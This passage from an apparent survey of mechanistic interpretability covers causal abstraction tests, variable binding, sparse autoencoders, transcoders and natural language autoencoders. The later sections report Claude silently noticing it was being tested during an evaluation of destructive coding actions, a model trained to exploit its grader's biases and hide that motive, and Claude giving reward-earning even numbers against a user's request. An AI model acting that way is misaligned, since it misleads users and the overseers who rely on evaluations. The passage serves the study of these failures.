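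But half the sum of the two activations is S, and half the difference is c. If the researcher changes the half-sum from 5 to 7 and keeps the half-difference at 4, the activations become 11 and 3, and the network outputs 11. Geometrically, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees and makes the swap along one of the new axes. A reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates like this is called an alignment map. In a large network nobody can guess the right rotation, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it by adjusting the rotation until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. The researcher then measures the learned rotation's accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

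Geiger and colleagues describe such a test on a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees. The network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match, such as two identical shapes and two identical faces, or if neither pair does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of individual units that matched these intermediate results, but they found a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

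### Following chains of assignments

Symbolic programs depend on variable binding, which means attaching a value to a name so that later steps can look it up. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to do this. Each program had 17 lines. Most lines assigned a variable either a digit or another variable, as in "m = 7", "t = m" and "g = t", and the last line was a query for the value of one variable. To find g, the network has to trace it through t and m to 7. The chains had up to four steps, and the other lines contained irrelevant chains, some of which branched off the relevant one.

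The network had 37.8 million parameters and trained on 450,000 programs. It first learned only that the answer is a digit, which made it right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains tended to start. Much later, its accuracy jumped again and ended above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

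To trace how the final network found its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain and copied activations from that run into the original one. In most programs, copying produced the new digit when done at the right-hand side of one assignment, then in later layers at the right-hand side of the next assignment in the chain, and finally at the queried variable. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps. This is some evidence that the network reuses an operation, as one would expect from a symbolic algorithm, rather than using a separate mechanism for each step.

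They also looked for separate representations of variable names and values. They used simple classifiers to find the 10 directions in the activations that best predicted the digit on a line and the 26 that best predicted the variable. Swapping the activations between programs along only those directions had the intended effect 92.17% of the time for digits and 87.08% for variables.

The network doesn't follow chains in every case, though. When the answer was on the first line, the digit usually went straight to the end of the program after the first layer, as it had when the network was relying on its early shortcut. The general mechanism had developed on top of this shortcut and overrode it when necessary. For four-step chains, the trace faded after the second assignment, so the experiments don't establish how the network completes the longest chains. Saying that the network follows the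 chain of assignments therefore describes nearly all of its answers, but describes its internal steps only in some cases.

### Roles in an abstract pattern

That network had been trained only on variable assignments. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a general-purpose language model. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words and asked it to complete a third. The pattern was either ABA, as in "dog lamp dog", or ABB, as in "dog lamp lamp". After "dog lamp dog" and "tree cup tree", for instance, the model should continue "pen moon" with "pen". It was right 95% of the time.

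They propose that the network completes the pattern using three kinds of attention head. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and identify which role it repeats, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role should come next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the incomplete example and output it.

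The test for roles uses two prompts. The first follows the pattern ABA: it contains "dog lamp dog" and "tree cup tree" and ends with "pen moon". The second follows the pattern ABB: it contains "lamp dog dog" and "cup tree tree" and ends with "moon pen". The third word of each example is the same in both prompts but has a different role, and the correct answer to both prompts is "pen". The test copies a head's output at those third words from the second prompt into the first. If the output carries only the word, the model's answer should not change. If it carries the role, the model should now treat the first prompt as an ABB problem and answer "moon", which is the correct answer to neither prompt.

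Swaps of this kind had the expected effect at the expected positions and layers. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far a swap shifted the model's preference from "pen" towards "moon", so a head could score well without changing the answer. Removing heads gave further evidence. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the heads to do as much damage.

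Yang and colleagues suggest that these results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that thinking requires symbols. But the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained traces of the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues think that the model only approximates the architecture they describe, as Smolensky would have expected. The task is also too simple to test whether the model meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard for implementing symbols, which requires parts to combine in the same way at every level of complexity, because a three-word pattern has only one level.

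Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such roles appear. They averaged the activations at the third word separately over many ABA examples and many ABB examples, then subtracted one average from the activations for a new prompt and added the other. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts where this made the network give the answer that fits the opposite rule.

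With 200 training examples the flip rate was near 0%, and with 100,000 it was 100%. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it also rose from 5% for networks that had learned two rules to 95% for networks that had learned ten. In another experiment, Li and Webb made some words appear only as A or only as B during training. When every word was restricted this way, the networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. The networks had apparently learned which words go with which role. When Li and Webb reversed those associations, networks with a small vocabulary failed, but networks with a larger one did well.

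The design of the network mattered much less. Transformers without some of the features that seem suited to symbol processing still had flip rates of about 90% or more, and plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention, gave similar results.

The small transformers had symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but they seem to have applied the rule differently. Early on, they copied the two words of the incomplete example to the final position and kept them in separate parts of the vector. Later layers then rotated the vector for an ABA problem, bringing the first word into the part that determines the output, and left it unchanged for an ABB problem. This resembles the swap matrix that exchanged John and Mary without retrieving either. The evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the roles because it comes from observing activations, not changing them. An intervention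 could test it by changing the words at their original positions in the middle layers. This should affect Llama's answer, because its retrieval heads would not yet have retrieved the words, but should make no difference in the small networks.

### Passing the test without running the algorithm

All of this evidence depends on swaps producing the predicted outputs, but a swap can do that even when the network doesn't use the algorithm being tested. For example, a network could add a, b and c in a single step. One unit holds the total, which the output copies, and a second unit holds c but has no effect on the output. For the base input of 2, 3 and 4, the first unit's activation is 9 and the second's is 4. For the source input of 6, 1 and 3, they are 10 and 3.

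We can now define S as the total minus c. It is 5 for the base input and 7 for the source input, as it should be. Changing S to 7 while keeping c at 4 means setting the total to 11, so the network answers 11. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is perfect. But the network never adds c to anything after this point, and deleting the unit for c would not affect its answers. The person who defined S did the subtraction and the addition. Geiger and colleagues give a logical circuit with the same peculiarity.

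This mapping is fairly simple, and more complicated ones can match a network to many more algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, if the mapping can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit, that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. Roughly, each state then identifies the input that produced it, so the mapping can compute the value of any variable from the state. It can also send each swapped combination of values to a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

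The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that hadn't been trained. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer neural network as the mapping to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and 100% of the swaps had the predicted result. On the task with two pairs of objects, they got over 80% for an untrained network. An untrained network doesn't run an algorithm for finding recipients in any useful sense, so the mapping must have learned to do the task itself.

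For one algorithm for the paired-objects task, which copies the first object and does everything else at the end, the mapping's accuracy never got much above 50%. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found, in *Parasite Features* (2026), that simple mappings can also mislead. They tested whether Pythia-1b, a small language model, follows a made-up rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". English has no such rule, so the model shouldn't follow it, and rotations gave only weak results. But when the mapping could also stretch and skew just two of the rotated dimensions, the swaps had a strong effect. The mapping had joined a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

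Sutter and colleagues found the same fault in a more plausible case. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units column. If Llama3.1-8b, a smaller relative of Llama3-70B, has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation had produced this result reliably, but the slightly looser mapping did. When they removed the two dimensions the mapping used, the model's accuracy on such sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly depended on those dimensions, although a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

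A map of the two dimensions showed that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it didn't change the answer. Moving at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by ten. For subject-verb agreement in number, which is a real rule of English, the direction that separated the inputs could also be the one that changed the output. The successful swaps were not evidence that the model has a variable for the carry, though it may still have one.

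### Many explanations of one network

Another approach is to try every possible explanation and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three units, which they had trained to compute "exclusive or", the function that gives the ones digit in the small binary adder. A network can compute this function in many ways. For example, instead of using the adder's method, it could check whether only the first input is on, check whether only the second is, and answer yes if either is true.

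They first deleted units and connections, and found 85 sub-networks that still computed the function perfectly. On average, each sub-network could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, with some for each algorithm.

These numbers overstate the problem somewhat. A sub-network that computes the function by itself may not be what produces the output when the other units are present, and a network with spare units may contain several copies of one variable. But explanations that assign different logic gates to the same units can't all be correct. The median number of readings of sub-networks also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced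 the number of explanations, presumably because fewer units were idle, but only up to about four functions.

People disagree about whether this matters. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it helps with prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that each network has a single underlying explanation, which a good account should match step by step. Williams and colleagues' view seems right for accounts at different levels of detail, since one can describe an adding machine by its columns or by its logic gates. It is less convincing when two accounts at the same level assign different functions to the same unit.

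### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) made a similar argument about physical objects. They argued that if running a program only requires a mapping from an object's states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun goes through a series of states. If we label one state "S is 5 and c is 4" and the next "the output is 9", then by this standard the rock has followed part of the algorithm for (a + b) + c. Searle's own example was a wall, which would count as running the word processor WordStar.

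Chalmers replied that an object must also be one that would have behaved correctly if its state had been different. If S had been 7, a real adding machine would have gone on to produce 11, but the labels on the rock don't determine what the rock would have done. He also required the program's state to have separate components, each with its own physical part, which rules out labelling the whole object's states one by one.

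Interchange interventions test these counterfactuals directly, but the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that they don't rule out trivial implementations. In a trivial implementation, every swap can have the predicted effect while the mapping carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the person labelling the rock does. Ruling out such implementations also requires a limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

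Geiger and colleagues accept this result. They think the network does implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because a researcher with the right mapping could control its outputs by changing the algorithm's variables, but they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. Someone with a stricter definition of implementation would say that the network does not run the algorithm at all. Either way, we need to restrict the mapping before we can learn much about how a network works from the claim that it runs a particular algorithm.

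### Restrictions that give the test content

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, and often only rotations, mainly because each unit in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can directly read a variable that lies along a direction. If only an eight-layer network can extract a variable, the next layer can't read it in one step. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on naming the recipient, eight-layer mappings did nearly perfectly throughout the model's training, whereas linear mappings improved roughly as the model learned the task.

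Requiring linearity can be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A linear test would have missed this encoding. The requirement can also be too loose, since S in the single-step network above was just the total minus c. No rotation of those two activations would have passed the test perfectly, but Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can produce false matches even under stricter conditions.

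It therefore helps to test the mapping on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues say this matters because we rarely want to explain only the cases we have already tested. If a mapping uses states that the network relies on, it should keep working when the network applies the same procedure to new material. They cite work in which variables found by linear mappings helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as when a price was in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

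A separate check is to remove the supposed variable, because a network that uses it should do worse without it. This check exposes the idle unit in the single-step network, and it cast serious doubt on whether the carry was really being used. Researchers can also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, or with a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. If the mapping scores well in those cases too, a high score is very weak evidence of what a network computes.

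The evidence for variables in transformers meets these standards fairly well. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of whole attention heads, so no learned mapping could have produced the result, and removing the heads ruined the model's performance. Li and Webb used simple averages. Wu and colleagues did learn which directions to swap, but they chose the directions that best predicted a digit or a name, not the ones that made the swaps succeed, which makes an accidental match between unrelated directions much less likely.

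None of the three tested a complete algorithm as causal abstraction requires, with every variable mapped to a part of the network and swapped both alone and in combination. They provide good evidence that some internal states carry roles, names and values separately, but less evidence about the steps that connect those states. The steps they found included a shortcut to the first line and what looks like a rotation, as well as looking up a value by its name.

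## Describing internal states in ordinary words

Researchers can test the claim that part of a network carries a sum, a name or a role by swapping activations, but someone has to propose the claim first. Researchers often start from the inputs that make a unit active and look for a word that describes them all. Hinton did this in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), with a network small enough to draw the relevant weights on a single page.

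### A unit for generations

The network learned about two families, one English and one Italian. Each had twelve people in three generations, and the two family trees were identical apart from the names. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to turn on the output unit for everyone who fit. For Colin and "aunt", it had to turn on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were similar. The input units for people fed into six hidden units, and those for relationships fed into another six. These twelve fed into a central layer of twelve units, then a layer of six, then the outputs. The family trees provided 104 examples. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, and did this twice, starting from different random weights. The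 network got all four right the first time and three the second.

He then looked at the weights leading to the six hidden units for people. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern of activations as their Italian counterpart. Another unit encoded the branch of the family, and another the generation. The training data did not label generations, but they are useful for the task. For example, if the person belongs to the oldest generation and the relationship is "husband", the answer also belongs to the oldest generation.

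None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton found this surprising at first, but the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. Someone who guessed the network's features from how people usually describe their relatives would have wrongly included sex.

The label "generation" summarises its unit well but is misleading about the middle generation, which the unit encodes with an intermediate activation. The word suggests three separate categories, while the unit produces a single number on a scale. Suppose its activations for the three generations are 0, 0.5 and 1. Whatever weight a later unit gives to this number, the effect of the middle generation falls halfway between the other two. A later unit with no other input therefore cannot respond to the middle generation alone. The small binary adder needed two hidden units for the same reason.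 Other parts of the family network have to do similar work, which the label does not describe.

The label also goes beyond the evidence. Everyone in the oldest generation of these families is a grandparent, so "grandparent" would describe that end of the scale equally well. The two labels would differ only for an old person without grandchildren, and the trees contain none. Hinton suggested avoiding such questions by listing the people for whom a unit is active. He noted that even this was an idealisation, because intermediate activations create borderline cases. The list is short with 24 people, but a unit in a language model can respond to any text, so researchers have to summarise.

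### Units with several meanings

Summarising is hard because most units in language models are polysemantic, meaning they are active in contexts that have nothing obvious in common. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

For example, two units can represent three features:

| Feature | Unit P | Unit Q |
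|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a text about law, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A later unit can detect a feature by taking the inner product of these activations with the feature's direction. This gives 1 for law and −0.5 for both cooking and tennis, so if the later units turn negative sums into 0, only law remains. But P has the same activation for law and tennis, so anyone trying to label P by itself would be puzzled by what the two have in common.

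The features interfere with each other when several are active. For a text about both cooking and law, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two features reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are active, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for text, since most topics are irrelevant to most sentences.

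### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If this is right, researchers should look for directions instead of single units. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on a language model's activations. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input as its output. To stop it from merely copying, a sparse autoencoder allows only a few of its many hidden units to be active at a time. One common version is:

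z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the activation vector from the language model and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Researchers treat each hidden unit's direction, given by a column of W₂, as a feature. In the example above, an autoencoder with three hidden units and k = 1 could turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), meaning "law only", and back.

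Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this objective doesn't reward features that people can understand. Many of the features turn out to be readable, but researchers have to establish that after training.

A sparse autoencoder finds features in the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes, although the transcoder may arrive at the same output by different steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which, and found recognisable patterns in about as many transcoder features as autoencoder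 features.

### Labels and their scores

To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They then give the label and some new passages to another language model, which predicts where the feature is active. If the predictions are good, the label gets a high score.

Sensitivity is the proportion of the feature's active cases that the predictions correctly identify, and specificity is the same proportion for inactive cases. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, found an average specificity of around 80% for automatically written labels.

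That sounds respectable, but nearly all features are inactive nearly all the time. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. Even if the predictions caught all 32, the false alarms would swamp them:

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted features that are really active |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 6,500 | 0.5% |
| 99% | About 330 | 9% |
| 99.9% | About 33 | 49% |

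The usual tests make this easy to miss, because they use about as many active cases as inactive ones. With 100 of each, a specificity of 80% produces only 20 false alarms.

A label can also score well when it describes only something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated the labelling of neurons, in 2023, acknowledged this. Such a label can fail on a different kind of text, just as "grandparent" would fail on a family with a childless great-uncle.

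### Replacing half a transcoder with words

Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, put labels to a much harder test by trying to run part of a model on feature activations that a language model had predicted from the labels. If a label specifies when a feature is active, a language model should be able to predict the feature's activation from it.

Paulo and Belrose trained their transcoder on the feed-forward network in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and generated a one-sentence label for each feature. Llama 3 8B, a larger model, read each label together with a passage and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature should be on the passage's last token. Paulo and Belrose kept the 32 highest predictions, fed them into the second half of the transcoder, and put the result into Pythia in place of the layer's own output.

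Llama's ratings were far too high to use without adjustment. Quantile normalisation keeps each feature's ratings in the same order but gives them the same distribution as the feature's true activations. The average feature is active on about one token in a thousand, so the adjustment typically sets all but the top thousandth of its ratings to zero.

Paulo and Belrose measured the damage using Pythia's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The unmodified model had a loss of 3.19, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 4% each time. They compared the modified models with earlier versions of Pythia saved during training.

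| What replaced the layer's output | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | Like Pythia after 25% of its training |
| Transcoder with adjusted predictions from labels | Like Pythia after 10–15% of its training |
| Zeros | About the same as adjusted predictions |
| Transcoder with unadjusted predictions | Like a model with barely any training |

Replacing the layer's features with predictions based on their labels therefore worked about as well as deleting the layer's contribution to Pythia. Replacing only some of the features didn't make the method work either. When Paulo and Belrose chose those features at random, instead of choosing the ones with the best labels, the predictions did more damage than zeros. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

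The outcome might be better today. The adjustment relied on a limited sample of predictions, and a version with a more accurate target distribution did do better than using zeros. Llama 3 8B is also weak compared with current models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same labels. But Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the labels, which were too vague to rule out the many contexts where a feature is inactive.

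Even perfect labels would have described only half of the transcoder in words. The labels specify when each feature activates, but what the feature adds to the layer's output remained a list of numbers.

### Translating whole activations into text

A feature's label has to fit every occasion when the feature is active. It may be easier to describe a single activation vector from one occasion, using as many words as necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

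A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

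Here h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation vector. If the average squared distance from h is 0.15 for ĥ and 0.5 for h̄, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Plain copies of the model write nonsense because they have never received an activation vector in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This gave a typical score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, using activations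 from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

### Checks against other evidence

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, scaled the difference between the two vectors, and added it to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation vector with the edited reconstruction had no such effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on an older model at a layer where researchers had previously located the rhyme.

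Other evidence came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's text kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

In another case, the model had to use a calculating tool on a problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this account.

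The most ambitious descriptions are of what a model believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested, although it never mentioned this in its output. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations. More realistic test questions tended to lower the measured awareness, and pushing the activations in a direction associated with being tested raised it.

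Šekrst and Geld object that these results do not show a belief, because a state that tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in the same ways. The objection seems right, but the measurements keep most of their practical use, because a state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use is worth knowing about even if "believes it is being tested" misdescribes it.

### What good reconstruction shows

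The training score compares the reconstructed vector with the original and doesn't check whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld give the imagined example of a state described as active for words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the part about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

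The two copies could even misuse words in the same way. If both swapped the words "cat" and "dog", every description of a passage about cats would be wrong, but the reconstructions would be as good as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the choice or order of words, but all three changes would leave the swap in place.

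Anyone who compared the descriptions with the original passages would notice that error at once, but claims about what the model is doing with the passage can't be checked so simply.

The claims that researchers can check are often false. On a text about Korean history, for instance, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They ran this analysis only on claims about the text, so it only weakly supports claims about the model's reasoning.

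The verbaliser is also a capable language model itself, so it can add things that it knows or infers. This complicates one of Anthropic's most impressive results. Researchers trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder discovered this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it had the relevant knowledge in its own weights. This isn't a problem if the aim is to find out what the model knows, but it makes it harder to show that a particular activation contained the information.

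A text that scores well on reconstruction must help to distinguish one activation vector from others, which a vague or irrelevant text could not do. But a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and behaviour may depend on a small part of the variance. For example, the activations that lead to "14" and "15" after an addition problem might differ very little.

Editing the verbaliser's text and observing how the model's behaviour changes is a much better test than reconstruction. In one experiment, a prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference to the activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it did more than insert the answer. Šekrst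 and Geld reply that the edit might have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would show that the state affects the choice but not that the state is a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that training on reconstruction made descriptions of three families of open models more useful for predicting behaviour, but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of unsupported details stayed flat during training for Claude.

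Chen traces part of the problem to scoring a single reconstructed vector. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the score cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

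In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with extensions such as using activations from several layers and positions. They tested whether the descriptions revealed, for example, that a hint had misled the model or that the model had silently made something up. Performance improved on every test early in training, but got worse on some with further training.

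Rewarding accuracy directly is also difficult. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an attempt to reward a verbaliser for making claims that the input supports. Measured accuracy rose because the verbaliser changed which of its sentences the measure counted, not because the input supported more of its claims.

### Describing a change instead of a state

All of these methods describe an activation at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that natural language autoencoders cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model implements. A description might mention 6, 8 and 14 without showing how the model got from 6 and 8 to 14.

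In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a natural language transcoder to fill this gap. It works like a natural language autoencoder, except that the verbaliser receives the difference between the vectors leaving and entering a stack of layers. In a first experiment, the stack was an entire small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.12 to 0.50. When Hao replaced the real difference with the reconstructed one, the model's top prediction stayed the same 29.5% of the time.

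Hao then checked whether each of 100 descriptions gave a plausible account of what should come next, and whether it was right about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely.

| | Right about the tokens | Wrong about the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible in context | 20 | 28 |
| Implausible in context | 28 | 24 |

Of the 48 plausible descriptions, only 20 (42%) were also right about the tokens, compared with 54% of the implausible ones. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that a reader could not have picked out the accurate descriptions by how sensible they sounded.

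A larger model may well do better, as Hao expects. But the conceptual problem would remain, because adding 6 and 8 could produce the same change as looking up a stored answer.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need to coin new words for machine concepts, on the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. They reject the assumption, shared by the methods so far, that ordinary language has the right words and the difficulty is choosing them.

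Hewitt and colleagues' best examples come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and they think it may have rested on a general pattern that people had not noticed. Researchers have since extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, which shows that people can learn at least some machine concepts that are new to them.

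Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would make researchers less likely to see what they expect to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit whose activation corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would give its concept a separate name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A separate name would also have suited Hinton's generation unit.

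Hewitt and colleagues more or less accept that a long enough description in existing words could express any new concept, but they argue that such descriptions are too clumsy to think with. Someone without a word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". Their title is therefore an exaggeration, because their argument is more about convenience than about what language can express. Convenience still matters a great deal. Biochemists could have described every phosphorylation by listing the atoms involved, but they would have found it much harder to see that the same operation recurs in many reactions.

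To show how new words might work, researchers added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only that token's embedding, so the model behaved exactly as before unless the new word appeared in the prompt. Each training example paired a prompt containing the word with a preferred and a rejected response.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirements on the test prompts with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. Another new word stood for variety, and it made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing gives a 69% chance after ten guesses.

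These two words taught human concepts to the machine, while the third demonstration used a new word to teach people one of the machine's concepts. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "good" on the differences between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When the new word was used to request "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, as if the recipe were dangerous. Refusals were often among the answers that Gemma rated lowest, so the new word revealed something about its standard of quality that the English word "good" would not.

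The new embedding is an input that changes the model's behaviour, but none of this identifies a state inside the network. Hewitt and colleagues did not examine which activations the embedding affected or whether the model used the same concept when the word was absent. They acknowledge that neologisms do not settle whether an explanation reflects the model's real concepts, and they count a word as successful if it helps people communicate with the model.

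A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words. One word, which started with the embedding of "single", was trained to produce incorrect answers. When asked about the word, the model accurately described this effect in plain English. Ordinary words were adequate here, but "incorrect" was a human concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. The harder test would be a word for a pattern that people had not noticed before, like AlphaGo's.

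## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good test of how far ordinary words can describe a network, because people agree on what it means to add two numbers. Researchers have traced in some detail how several models solve problems such as 36 + 59 = 95.

### A rough size and a last digit

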